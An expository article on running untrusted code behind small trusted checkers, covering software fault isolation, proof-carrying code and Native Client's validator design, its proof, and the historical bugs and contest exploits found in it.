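# Running untrusted code behind a small trusted checker: software fault isolation, Native Client, WebAssembly and eBPF

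## What does it mean to admit code through a small checker?

Computers constantly run programs written by strangers. A web page sends code to every visitor's browser. A cloud customer uploads code to a machine that other customers also use. A monitoring tool loads code into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one stray write to memory can crash the whole machine. One way to run such code safely is to have a small program, the checker, read the code before it runs and accept it only after confirming that it will stay confined.

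Four families of systems work this way. Software fault isolation (SFI), which dates from 1993, confines ordinary machine code by adding instructions that keep its addresses in range. Native Client was Google's version of SFI for the Chrome browser. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that all the major browsers accept. Edge-computing providers, which run their customers' code on servers close to users, also rely on it to keep those customers apart. eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, after the kernel's checker has passed them, to filter network traffic or trace what the system is doing. Native Client's and WebAssembly's developers call this kind of checker a validator, and eBPF's developers call it a verifier.

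A producer, who may be careless, hostile or unknown, writes or compiles the code. The host is the browser, server or kernel that will run it. The host's designers set a policy, the property that every admitted program must have, and the checker decides whether a given program has it. *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) states the exact policy for SFI. Every read and write must fall inside one data region, and every jump must land either inside one code region or at a permitted entry point outside it. One check before the program starts is enough because the two regions do not overlap, so code that obeys these rules cannot rewrite itself or run its data as instructions.

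The checker gives the same result for the same bytes whether a stranger, a colleague or an AI model wrote them. A digital signature, the more familiar safeguard, establishes only where the code came from, so a trusted signer can still sign an unsafe program.

Why should a small program be able to police the output of a large one? Consider Sudoku. A program that solves the puzzles has to guess, deduce and backtrack, and a fast one can be long and hard to follow. A program that checks a finished grid only has to confirm that each row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are still in place. Anyone can read such a checker in a minute, and once it exists nobody has to trust the solver. (The part about the clues matters. Without it, a solver could hand over a flawless grid for some other puzzle.)

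The same division of labour works for code. An optimising compiler is too large for its users to read in full. If a separate checker inspects the compiler's output, a compiler bug may produce a program that the checker rejects, or one that gives wrong answers inside its sandbox, but it does not endanger the host. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for this guarantee to hold. With a separate checker, the tool that rewrites the code is no longer part of that base, which Tan counts as a main advantage of SFI.

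### Why a careful checker turns away safe programs

A checker can make a false acceptance, which lets unsafe code through, or a false rejection, which turns away safe code because the checker cannot establish that it is safe. (Writers on program analysis often call a false rejection a false alarm or a false positive, since their tools look for faults.) A checker is sound if it never makes a false acceptance. A false acceptance may give an attacker control of the host, while a false rejection takes up some of a programmer's time, so designers aim for soundness and accept some false rejections.

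No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will break the confinement policy. This is a case of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, rather than of their text, and shows that no procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program unless all programs have it or none do. The proof for confinement is short. Take any program A, and build a program B that runs A harmlessly inside its own memory and then, if A finishes, writes one byte outside that memory. B breaks the policy exactly when A finishes, so a checker that always gave the right answer could determine whether any program A finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it.

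*Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to one method of program analysis, lists three limitations, at least one of which a tool must have: it may fail to terminate on some programs, it may be unsound, or it may raise false alarms. A debugging aid can be useful even if it misses some faults, but a checker that guards a kernel must not miss any. It also cannot run forever while a user waits for a page to load, so it must reject some safe programs. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) notes that the right kind of approximation lets an analysis cover every possible execution of a program, which testing never does.

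Strictly, the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a checker could in principle run the program until a machine state repeated. But a single megabyte of memory has more than 2^8,000,000 possible states, so this is impractical.

A checker that works by tracking which values each variable might hold will reject some safe programs. For example, a program might search for positive whole numbers x, y and z, of any size, with x³ + y³ = z³, and write outside its memory if it finds them. The program is safe, because mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that no such numbers exist. But the checker can't prove that theorem, so it rejects the program. The producer can delete the write, guard it with a test that the checker recognises, or send the proof along with the code.

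### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system around the second remedy, which they called proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The producer supplies machine code with a proof certificate, a machine-readable proof that the code obeys the host's policy. The host only has to check the proof.

The host's designers first publish three things: a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, a set of inference rules, and a precondition stating what will be true when the host calls the code. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. Each load from an address a adds the requirement rd(a), "a is readable"; each store adds wr(a), "a is writable"; each branch splits the formula into cases. If the precondition implies the finished formula, the code makes no forbidden access.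 The code's producer proves that implication and ships the proof. The host then computes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof is valid for that formula. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula will normally change and the proof will fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too.

One of their examples concerns a kernel table whose entries each consist of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both, but may write the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel passes the address of the tag in a register, r0. Writing m[a] for the contents of memory at address a, the precondition is:

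rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8) and (if m[r0] ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8))

The program, seven instructions long, adds one to the data word where the tag allows it. Its author deliberately made it a little awkward, so that it reaches the tag by adding 8 to the address and then subtracting 8 again. The formula for it is:

rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r0 + 8 − 8) and (if m[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8))

The proof works by cancelling the eights. Because registers hold 64 bits and their arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, the rule that permits this applies only if the starting value fits in a register. The precondition must also state that it does.

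Such conditions are easy to forget. If the search for cubes above used 64-bit registers instead of whole numbers of any size, x = 2^22, y = 1, z = 1 would be a solution, because x³ = 2^66 wraps round to zero. The program would then write outside its memory, even though the old theorem would still be true.

Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small routines that a kernel runs on each incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. They wrote four by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor, ranging from 8 to 47 instructions. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. Their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it succeeded without help. The proof checker, about five pages of C, confirmed one in 0.8 to 2.4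 milliseconds, thousands of times faster than the prover found it.

After that single check, the filters ran with no added tests. On a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy campus network, they were about ten times as fast as equivalents written for the BSD Packet Filter, the interpreter from which eBPF descends, and about 25% faster than versions with SFI's inserted instructions. For the filter that picked out one TCP port, the faster running made up for the time spent checking it after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and 28,000 compared with SFI. At the network's rate of roughly a thousand packets a second, that is about a second and half a minute, respectively. The comparison with SFI is slightly inexact because the SFI versions had a slightly different policy, which let them read the whole 2,048-byte block around a packet.

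The four programs were also easy ones, with no loops. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, by hand. Their prover was "admittedly a toy" and sometimes got stuck until the programmer added another fact about arithmetic. Proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, although theirs did not. A few months later, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula thought it unlikely that proving programs after the fact would scale to realistic sizes, and looked instead to compilers that would emit a proof alongside the code. The experiment showed that checking can be quick and simple, but it left open who would produce the proofs, a question researchers have since returned to for eBPF.

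### How much is left to trust

Five pages of C understates the size of the trusted base, because it counts only the proof checker. The procedure that produces the formula must also be trusted, since if it has a bug, the host checks a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this procedure alone took 23,000 lines of C in a later commercial implementation. The inference rules must be trusted too, because one false axiom can be enough to prove anything.

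Andrew Appel's group at Princeton tried to find out how small the trusted base could be. In their design, the host has a logical description of what each instruction does instead of a procedure for producing formulas, and the producer must prove everything else from that description. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reports a trusted base of under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java and 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java systems. It also cites a rate of about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first browsers that ran Java. At that rate, the ordinary systems would contain between 17 and 67 such bugs, and the Princeton system about one. The group concedes that lines of code are a crude measure, but a difference this large is probably still meaningful.

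More than half of those 2,700 lines (1,465) describe how the Sparc processor encodes its instructions and what each one does. The program that checks proofs is considerably shorter than this description. Engineers can prove a checker's code correct, and some have, but a proof about a machine is only as reliable as the machine description it assumes.

Java put a checker into wide public use long before anyone had a trusted base that small. From the mid-1990s, browsers downloaded small Java programs called applets and checked them with a bytecode verifier before running them. Necula, in a later textbook chapter also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, treats the verifier as related to his own system because it relies on type declarations that the untrusted code carries with it. Appel points out that the verifier's guarantee also required a bug-free garbage collector and a bug-free just-in-time compiler,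 which turns the checked bytecode into machine code on the user's computer.

### Five places where the guarantee can fail

A checker may accept a program, and the program may still do harm, for any of five reasons:

1. The checker's model of the machine is wrong, so that an instruction does something on the real processor that the model leaves out.
2. The checker's own code has a bug, and it accepts a program that its rules forbid.
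3. A compiler that runs after the check turns a safe program into unsafe machine code.
4. The host interface, meaning the functions and shared data through which confined code affects anything outside its sandbox, lets a program do damage with calls that the policy permits.
5. The processor runs instructions ahead of time on a guess and leaves traces of secret data in its cache, a component that Necula and Lee, like most people in 1996, left out of their model as irrelevant to the task.

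## How does software fault isolation keep machine code inside its own memory?

In the early 1990s, the standard way to protect a program from a faulty add-on was to run the add-on as a separate process, in memory that the hardware kept apart. Every call between the two had to go through the operating system and took a hundred to a thousand times as long as an ordinary function call. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) kept the add-on in the program's address space and changed the add-on's instructions so that it could not write or jump outside its own area of memory. They tried the method on POSTGRES, a database that let users load their own C functions to handle new data types, such as polygons.

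Each add-on gets two segments of memory, one for its code and one for its data. A segment's size is a power of two, and the segment starts at a multiple of that size, so all its addresses begin with the same high bits. McCamant and Morrisett (2005), in *Efficient, Verifiable Binary Sandboxing for a CISC Architecture*, give the example of a 16-megabyte data segment that runs from 0xda000000 to 0xdaffffff. Each digit in these hexadecimal addresses stands for four bits, and an address lies in the segment exactly when its first two digits after 0x are "da".

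Some instructions need no protection while the program runs. A jump or store to a fixed address contains that address in the instruction itself, so a tool can check it beforehand. Stores and jumps that take their address from a register, one of the processor's few built-in storage slots, are harder to check beforehand, since the address may depend on anything the program has done so far. Programs can't avoid such indirect jumps because every function uses one to return to its caller.

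Before each of these instructions, the compiler inserts two more. The first clears the high bits of the address with a bitwise AND, and the second sets them to the segment's own pattern with a bitwise OR. Here is what happens to an address outside the example segment and to one already inside it:

| Step | Stray address | Legitimate address |
|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 0xbf00c3d4 | 0xda12f0c8 |
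| After AND with 0x00ffffff | 0x0000c3d4 | 0x0012f0c8 |
| After OR with 0xda000000 | 0xda00c3d4 | 0xda12f0c8 |

The legitimate address is unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before. The stray address now points somewhere in the add-on's own data. The add-on will probably compute wrong results, but the host is unharmed. Wahbe and colleagues also built a version that compares the high bits and halts the program if they are wrong. This version inserts four instructions instead of two, but it shows a programmer exactly which instruction used the bad address.

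### Jumping past the mask

A hostile program could skip the masking by jumping straight to the store, because the policy lets an indirect jump land anywhere in the code segment. Wahbe and colleagues made such a jump harmless by dedicating a register to masked addresses. Only the inserted instructions may change that register, and every store that needs masking must take its address from it.

Suppose the dedicated register still holds 0xda00c3d4 from an earlier store. If the program jumps directly to another store, it writes to 0xda00c3d4 again. If it jumps to the OR, that instruction sets bits that are already set, and the write goes to the same place. The register can hold a bad address only between the AND and the OR, and the processor always runs the OR after the AND.

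The full scheme reserves five registers: one for masked data addresses, one for masked code addresses, one for the mask and two for the segments' bit patterns. The MIPS and Alpha processors that Wahbe and colleagues used each had about 32 registers, and compiled code ran nearly as fast without the five.

### What the checker has to confirm

When the host loads the add-on, the checker reads its machine code and must establish four things:

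1. Every direct jump lands in the code segment, and every store to a fixed address lands in the data segment.
2. Every other store or jump takes its address from the dedicated register for that purpose.
3. After any instruction that changes one of those two registers, the code restores the right high bits before it uses the register or reaches any jump.
4. No instruction changes the mask or the segment patterns, and none calls the operating system directly.

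The add-on can leave its segment only through a jump table, a list of permitted exits that the host places in the code segment, where the add-on cannot alter it.

If the dedicated registers hold valid addresses when the add-on starts, these conditions ensure that they are valid at every later store and jump. The add-on also cannot overwrite its own code, so the instructions that run are the ones the checker examined. The checker only has to confirm that the masking is there, without predicting which address a store will use. However, it rejects almost every program from an ordinary compiler, even harmless ones, so producers must recompile their code with a compiler whose output follows the rules.

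Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the checker detects any missing mask. McCamant and Morrisett point out that several later systems dropped the separate checker and trusted the compiler or rewriting tool instead, and they show how this failed in one of them, MiSFIT.

MiSFIT relied on the compiler to keep the stack pointer, the register that marks the top of a program's working memory, within bounds. McCamant and Morrisett wrote a short C program that requests 16 more bytes of stack in a loop until the stack pointer reaches an address the attacker has chosen. The program then calls a function, and the processor writes the function's arguments at that address. The compiler was working as intended, since nobody had designed it to contain hostile programs.

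### Guard regions

Programs frequently read and write at a small fixed offset from the address in a register, such as 12 bytes past the stack pointer. Masking the final address would require a third inserted instruction to add the offset first. Wahbe and colleagues avoided this by masking only the register and leaving unmapped guard regions on each side of the segment, each wider than any offset an instruction can contain. If adding the offset takes the address outside the segment, it falls in a guard region and the hardware stops the program.

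They also treated the stack pointer as a dedicated register and masked it when the program changed it, rather than each time the program used it. A small change needs no mask if the program uses the pointer before its next jump, because a pointer that has moved into the guard region causes a fault when used. MiSFIT's loop broke this condition by moving the pointer thousands of times without accessing memory.

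McCamant and Morrisett's system, PittSFIeld, allowed at most 255 changes of at most 255 bytes each between masks, followed by an access at most 255 bytes further on. The total is at most 65,280 bytes, just less than the system's 65,536-byte guard region.

### Why x86 code needed bundles

McCamant and Morrisett built PittSFIeld because the 1993 method did not work on the x86 processors in most personal computers. On MIPS and Alpha, every instruction is four bytes long and starts at a multiple of four, so a jump can only land on an instruction that the checker has read. x86 instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. For example, the five bytes b8 cd 80 00 00 put a number into a register, but if a program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads cd 80, which on 32-bit Linux is a call to the operating system. A checker that read the instructions in order would miss this call.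 Checking every possible starting point would not help much, because ordinary programs contain many such accidental instructions, and changing them would usually break the intended ones.

PittSFIeld divides the code into aligned 16-byte blocks, which McCamant and Morrisett call chunks and later writers call bundles. The rewriting tool pads the code with instructions that do nothing, so that no instruction straddles two bundles. It also adds code that clears the last four bits of every indirect jump's target, so that the jump can only land at the start of a bundle. It puts each function call at the end of a bundle so that the return address, which is the address of the next instruction, is the start of a new one.

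The bundles also make dedicated registers unnecessary. If a mask and its store are in the same bundle, no jump can reach the store without executing the mask first. This helped on the 32-bit x86, which had only eight general registers.

PittSFIeld also cut the mask to one instruction by its choice of addresses. Its data segment starts at 0x20000000, a number with a single bit set, and the segment of the same size at address zero stays empty. An AND with 0x20ffffff turns 0xbf00c3d4 into 0x2000c3d4, in the data segment, and 0xda00c3d4 into 0x0000c3d4, in the empty segment, where a write does no harm.

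The checker was a Perl script of about 450 lines, plus 150 shared with the rewriting tool. It worked on the output of a standard disassembler, so that much larger program was also part of the trusted base. McCamant and Morrisett acknowledge that a more careful version would read the bytes itself. Native Client's validator for 32-bit x86 later used the same kind of alignment, with 32-byte bundles.

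### Two cheaper schemes, for ARM and 64-bit x86

Native Client's first version also relied on memory segments, an old x86 hardware feature that confined reads and writes without inserted instructions. ARM processors have no such feature, and 64-bit x86 processors dropped most of it. In 2010, Sehr, Muth and colleagues at Google therefore went back to inserted instructions for both. Their paper, *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, describes a separate design for each processor that exploits its peculiarities.

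On 32-bit ARM, the untrusted code gets the lowest gigabyte of memory, where the top two bits of every address are zero. ARM can make almost any instruction conditional on the result of an earlier test, so a protected store looks like this:

```
tst   r0, #0xc0000000
streq r1, [r0, #12]
```

The first instruction tests the top two bits of the address in r0. The second stores r1 at 12 bytes past that address, but only if both bits were zero, so a stray store usually has no effect. Clearing the bits instead would also be safe, but on the Cortex-A8, a common chip, the store would have to wait two cycles for the new address, tripling the time added by the inserted instruction. Both instructions sit in one 16-byte bundle, so the scheme doesn't need to reserve any registers, and guard regions catch any store that the 12-byte offset carries outside the sandbox. Indirect jumps do use a mask, which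 clears the top two bits of the target address to keep the jump in the sandbox and the bottom four to send it to the start of a bundle.

The team could not reuse this layout on 64-bit x86, because some versions of Windows put trusted code or data at low addresses. They gave the untrusted code a 4 GB region elsewhere and reserved one register, r15, for its starting address. An instruction that writes to the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit x86 register also clears the upper 32. After a 32-bit addition, for instance, the register holds a number below 4 GB, so adding it to r15 gives an address in the region. Programs do a lot of 32-bit arithmetic anyway, so the masking often needs no extra instruction.

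An x86 store can also multiply the number by up to 8, add an offset of up to 2 GB, and start from the stack pointer instead of r15. In the worst case, the store can reach nearly 38 GB past the start of the region. Sehr and colleagues therefore left 40 GB unmapped on each side, which takes up very little of a 64-bit address space.

### Why these schemes left reads alone

Neither design stops untrusted code from reading outside its sandbox, although the policy Tan describes covers reads as well as writes. Native Client ran each untrusted module in a separate process from the browser, so the browser's cookies and passwords were not in memory the module could read. But the module shared its process with Native Client's trusted runtime. A write outside the sandbox could have changed a return address on the runtime's stack and let the module take over the process, so writes had to be confined.

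Wahbe and colleagues also left reads unprotected by default, mainly to save time, since programs read memory very often. Their main concern was accidental damage to the host's data, which a stray read can't cause. They offered a version that confined reads too, but it slowed programs considerably more. Leaving reads unconfined is reasonable if the process holds nothing secret, but a host that keeps many customers' programs in one process must confine reads as well.

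### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Zachary Yedidia at Stanford designed a system for such hosts. Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, confines reads, writes and jumps on 64-bit ARM processors, where every instruction is again four bytes long and there are 31 general registers. Each sandbox is a 4 GB region that starts at a multiple of 4 GB. One reserved register, x21, always holds the region's starting address, and another, x18, always holds some address inside it. A single instruction keeps x18 valid:

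```
add x18, x21, w1, uxtw
```

One instruction takes the lower 32 bits of register x1 and adds them to x21, which holds the sandbox's starting address. If the sandbox starts at 0x700000000 and x1 holds the stray address 0x55aa12345678, the result is 0x712345678, which is inside the sandbox. Because the calculation is a single instruction, a jump can't land partway through it, so the design needs no bundles. For the simplest loads and stores, the processor can do the same addition as part of the memory access, so the rewriting tool adds no instruction.

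Yedidia's layout packs the sandboxes side by side, with 48 KB guard regions at their edges, and fits about 65,000 of them into one process. Direct jumps can reach 128 MB in either direction, so the last 128 MB of each sandbox contains no code. This keeps a program from jumping into a neighbour's code. Hardware page protection stops a program from overwriting its own code. A program requests a service from the host by calling an address from a read-only table.

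The checker reads the code once and confirms that every instruction is on a permitted list, that only safe instructions change the reserved registers, and that every load, store and indirect jump uses either a reserved register or a form of address that is safe by construction. In 2024 its core was 300 lines of Rust, excluding the disassembler, the file reader and the list of instructions, which Yedidia concedes were larger than he would like. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) reports a newer checker of about 400 lines that reads more than 500 MB of code a second.

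A short checker can still be wrong. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, report that earlier versions of the checker accepted unsafe programs because the designers had not realised how certain permitted instructions could change registers. Yedidia has since removed an optimisation that let programs skip some masks on the stack pointer, so the checker no longer has to keep track of earlier instructions. Permitted instructions may now appear in any order, which made it practical to prove the rules sound one instruction at a time.

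By 2026 the system was moving toward ordinary use. Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues had proposed adding its rewriting step to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and keeping the checker as a separate program. LLVM's documentation for version 22.1 describes the system only for 64-bit ARM. By August 2026, LLVM's development documentation also listed a 64-bit x86 version, but it lacked the rewriting of memory accesses and jumps needed to confine a program. The system also has a mode that leaves reads unprotected for speed, much as Native Client did.

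Yedidia's abstract for a March 2026 talk, which Alan Karp forwarded to a mailing list, mentions a planned deployment in Android's media software and work with Mozilla to confine Firefox's JavaScript engine. In both cases the host's own engineers choose and compile the code, so the concern is bugs that an attacker might exploit through a malicious video or web page. The checker is still useful there because it catches mistakes in LLVM's rewriting step that would otherwise leave a library unconfined.

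## How did Native Client make x86 code checkable, and what was wrong with its checker?

Native Client let a web page send ordinary x86 machine code to the browser, which ran it without asking the user. Microsoft's ActiveX, the best-known earlier way of putting machine code in web pages, used a signature to show the user who had published the code, and the user decided whether to trust them. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) point out in *Native Client* that attackers commonly exploited that decision. Their validator therefore treats every piece of untrusted code, which they call a module, as potentially hostile.

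### One string of bytes, several programs

An x86 instruction can be anywhere from 1 to 15 bytes long, as Trail of Bits' *Destroying x86_64 instruction decoders with differential fuzzing* (2019) explains. The processor works out each length from the bytes it finds, so what these six bytes do depends on where it starts:

`81 c3 90 cd 80 f4`

| Processor starts at | Bytes it reads first | What it does |
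|---|---|---|
| First byte | 81 c3 90 cd 80 f4 | Adds a constant to the register ebx |
| Second byte | c3 | Returns to the address on top of the stack |
| Third byte | 90, then cd 80 | Does nothing, then calls the operating system |

A checker that decodes an instruction only from its first byte misses a system call hidden in the later bytes. Native Client prevents jumps into the middle of an instruction much as PittSFIeld did, using 32-byte bundles and some hardware support.

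### The seven rules

Yee and colleagues require seven things of a module:

- C1: Nothing can write to the code once it is in memory. The operating system's page protection enforces this.
- C2: The module's addresses start at zero and its code starts at 64 KB. Native Client keeps its own entry points in the space below.
- C3: Every indirect jump or call is a fixed pair of instructions, the first of which masks the target.
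- C4: At least one halt instruction follows the code and fills the rest of its last memory page, so a program that runs off the end stops.
- C5: No instruction, and no masked pair, crosses a 32-byte boundary.
- C6: Reading the code from its start, one instruction after another, turns up every valid instruction.
- C7: Every direct jump or call goes to one of those instructions.

None of the rules mentions loads and stores, because 32-bit x86 processors can confine those themselves. Native Client sets up one memory segment that ends where the module's code ends, and others that cover the module's 256 MB of memory. The processor compares every address with the segment's limit and stops the program if the address is too high. The compiler has to insert instructions only for indirect jumps:

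```
and eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp eax
```

The first instruction clears the last five bits of the target, which rounds it down to a multiple of 32. If eax holds 0x10037, an address 55 bytes into the code, the mask turns it into 0x10020, the start of the second bundle. The 1993 method also needed an OR to force the address into the right segment. In Native Client, the addresses start at zero and the hardware catches anything past the end, so the pair of instructions takes 5 bytes instead of 14.

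The validator also rejects instructions that call the operating system directly or change the segments. It rejects indirect jumps that take their targets straight from memory, because a module can run several threads at once, and one thread could change the address just after another had checked it. It rejects the ordinary return instruction for the same reason, since that instruction takes its target from the stack, which is in memory. A Native Client function instead copies the return address into a register and returns through a masked pair. Calls come at the end of a bundle, as in PittSFIeld, so the mask doesn't alter the true return address.

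### Two passes over the code

The validator's first pass decodes the code one instruction at a time from the beginning. It rejects the module if an instruction is on the banned list or crosses a 32-byte boundary. Otherwise it records the instruction's address and moves forward by the instruction's length. At an indirect jump or call, it rejects the module unless the previous instruction is the right mask and is in the same bundle.

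During this pass the validator also builds a second list, of places where a direct jump may land. It includes every recorded instruction except indirect jumps and calls, since a program that jumped straight to one of those would skip the mask. The second pass computes the target of each direct jump and call, and rejects the module if any target is not on this list.

The validator had fewer than 600 C statements, which compiled to about 6,000 bytes. The instruction decoder took up 1,700 of those bytes and the rules 3,400, and the rest was code to identify the processor. On a laptop, the validator checked about 30 MB of code a second. It could be this small partly because the hardware guarded memory. The validator had to determine how long each instruction was, whether it was allowed and whether it was a jump, but rarely what it computed.

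### The proof and its assumptions

Yee and colleagues prove that a module which passes can never run an instruction that the validator has not read. Let S be the set of addresses that the first pass recorded. Suppose the processor runs an instruction in S and then one outside it. There are only three ways it could have got there:

1. It went on to the following instruction. But the first pass moved forward by exactly the same distance and recorded the address it reached, so that address is in S.
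2. It took a direct jump or call. But the second pass confirmed that the target was on the list of permitted targets, all of which are in S.
3. It took an indirect jump or call. The mask must have run immediately before, so the target is a multiple of 32. The first pass read the code without gaps, and if no instruction had started at that multiple of 32, some instruction would have crossed it, and the validator would have rejected the module. So this address is in S too.

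Each case ends in a contradiction, so execution that starts in S stays there.

The argument is short and correct, provided that the decoder gives every instruction the same length and meaning as the processor does, the processor behaves as its makers say, and the code in memory remains the code that the validator checked. Yee and colleagues themselves note that the proof covers only ordinary jumps and calls, not exceptions, which occur when the processor hits an error and the operating system takes over.

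The decoder is probably the hardest of these to get right. *Verified Software-Based Fault Isolation*, by Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, calls writing a good x86 decoder by hand "essentially impossible", given thousands of operation codes and prefixes, which are extra bytes before an instruction that change its meaning or length. One of the slides reads "Harder than I thought!!", although Greg Morrisett had already co-written PittSFIeld.

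### Bugs before the contest

Google's engineers tested the decoder on randomly generated instructions, on every valid x86 instruction, and on working modules with random changes (fuzzing). Yee and colleagues report that these tests at first exposed "critical implementation defects", which they don't describe, and that later rounds found nothing. The assumption that failed here was that the validator's code did what its designers intended.

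Some processors also had faults. An early validator let modules use instruction prefixes fairly freely, and certain modules made the test machine hang until someone switched it off and on again. The validator had decoded the instructions correctly, but the chip did not behave as documented. The engineers then limited modules to prefixes with a known use, and the hangs stopped. Such a hang is a nuisance, but it doesn't give an attacker control of the machine.

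The first exploit from outside Google arrived in December 2008. Chen (2008) explained the bug in a mailing-list message for the project, *Kudos for the first validated exploit!* The validator was supposed to accept only calls to an address in a register, but it also accepted a similar two-byte call that reads its target from the memory location the register points to. The mask had aligned the address in the register, but not the one in memory, so the call could go to any byte of the module's code. Brad Chen fixed this by adding one extra test in two places.

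The proof could not have revealed this mistake because it treats the check for a masked pair as a single step that is always correct, and the bug was inside that step. The paper contained the same mistake. A reader of the list noticed that the paper's printed code for the masked pair showed the forbidden form, although the text beside it ruled that form out. David Sehr, one of the paper's authors, confirmed that this was a typographical error, and Chen admitted to mixing up the two common notations for x86 code.

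### The 2009 contest

Google then ran a public contest from 25 February to 5 May 2009, with cash prizes for breaking the system. More than 600 people took part, according to Google's results announcement, *Native Client Security Contest* (2009). A panel of mostly academic judges, including Morrisett, picked five winning teams. Google's *Security Contest Archive* lists 20 issues from those teams, 12 of them from Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes, who took first place.

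One of the winners' bugs was in the decoder. Some prefixes can change where a jump goes, so the validator has to check the prefixes on every jump. *Exploiting Native Client* (Hawkes, 2009) explains that the validator checked them on jumps with one-byte operation codes but missed conditional jumps with two-byte codes. The processor could therefore jump somewhere other than the target the second pass had approved. The proof's first assumption failed because the validator and the processor decoded the same bytes differently.

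Another bug involved the direction flag, a single bit in the processor that determines whether block copies run up or down through memory. Any program can set it, and the validator allowed modules to do so. But Native Client's runtime, the trusted code that modules call for services, did not reset the flag when a module called it, so the runtime's own copies could run backwards and overwrite the wrong memory. The designers had accounted for where a module could jump and what memory it could touch, but overlooked how the processor state it left behind could affect trusted code.

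Dowd and Hawkes also found a way to change code after the validator had read it. Rule C1 prevents a module from writing to its code, but the runtime let a module release and reuse memory even when that memory held checked code. Rohlf (2012), in *Google Native Client*, notes that the engineers easily fixed this by checking the request properly. The validator had worked correctly, but the host interface had broken the assumption that the code stays the same.

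Chris Rohlf, who was on the team that came second, reports in his history of Native Client's bugs that only a few let a module run unchecked code. Most of the bugs were memory errors in the trusted parts around the validator. One in the browser plugin could give an attacker control of the browser as soon as the user visited a web page.

Google concluded that the contestants had found clever exploits but "nothing that pointed to a fundamental flaw in the design". Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, was unconvinced, and the same day he wrote a mailing-list post titled *The inability to deliver a secure implementation is an architectural flaw* (Aitel, 2009). He compared Google's post with an earlier American study in which seven analysts spent ten weeks testing how well VMware isolates one system from another and also found the results encouraging.

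Google's distinction between design and code is fair for the 32-bit validator. Engineers could fix the prefix bug and the memory-call bug with small changes, and the seven rules remained in place. But the distinction makes no difference to someone whose browser an attacker has taken over. Aitel's remark is best read as a prediction that such bugs would keep coming, and Hawkes, who thought Native Client might well succeed, predicted the same.

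The security researcher Halvar Flake replied to Aitel with a more technical worry. The validator's checks are valid only if every jump is aligned. An attacker who finds one bug anywhere that produces an unaligned jump can defeat the whole inner defence, because the attacker's own module is already in memory, full of accidental instructions that nobody has checked.

### The 64-bit validator

The 64-bit version had no memory segments to confine loads and stores, so its validator had to check them as well as jumps. Google's *NaCl SFI model on x86-64 systems* gives a much longer set of rules than the original seven. Every memory access must start from one of four registers that always hold safe addresses. If the program adds a variable offset, the instruction just before the access must write the lower 32 bits of the offset's register, which normally clears the upper 32.

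The instructions bsf and bsr broke this rule. They search a number for a bit set to 1 and write its position to a register. If the number is zero, no bit is set, and the processor may leave the register unchanged. The register's upper half then keeps its old value, which the next instruction can use to reach memory far outside the sandbox. Rohlf lists this as an escape that Google's own developers reported. The designers had assumed that an instruction with a 32-bit result always writes that result, but Intel's manual at the time called the register's contents undefined in this case.

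Mark Seaborn's *Native Client's NTDLL patch on x86-64 Windows* (2012) describes another hole, caused by the way Windows handles errors. He found it in 2011, before Chrome switched Native Client on by default. When a program causes an error, Windows runs one of its own functions on the stack that the program was using. In the 64-bit sandbox, that stack is in the module's memory, where another of the module's threads can change it. The Windows function calls others that end with an ordinary return instruction, so an attacker who changed the stack could make one of them return to any address. Native Client bans that instruction in modules for this reason.

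The validator and the processor both worked correctly. The proof for the 32-bit version had left out exceptions, but this did no harm there because Windows ended the process when the stack segment was unusual. The 64-bit version lost this protection because it no longer used segments. Seaborn's team overwrote the start of the Windows function, in Native Client's own process only, so that an error in a module ends the process at once. The fix depends on undocumented behaviour that Microsoft could change without notice.

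The same bytes can form instructions of different lengths on processors from different makers. A 2015 thread on the binutils mailing list, *PR binutis/18386*, discusses a jump in 64-bit code with the prefix byte 66. Intel's chips ignore the prefix and read a four-byte distance after the operation code, while AMD's chips apply it and read two bytes. The remaining two bytes are therefore part of the jump on Intel's chips and the start of the next instruction on AMD's. No single decoding is correct for both, so a checker should reject the jump. Chromium's test files show that the 64-bit validator similarly rejects instructions with repeated prefixes, a related oddity.

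*Breaking The x86 ISA* (Domas, 2017) also describes instructions that no manual lists. The 64-bit validator is protected from most of these because it accepts only instructions on a permitted list, whereas a list of banned instructions would have let unknown ones through.

The public record does not give the cause of some flaws. In the release notes for a February 2012 Chrome update, Google (2012) credited Chromium developer Nick Bray with finding a medium-severity "Native client validator error", which the official vulnerability database lists as unspecified.

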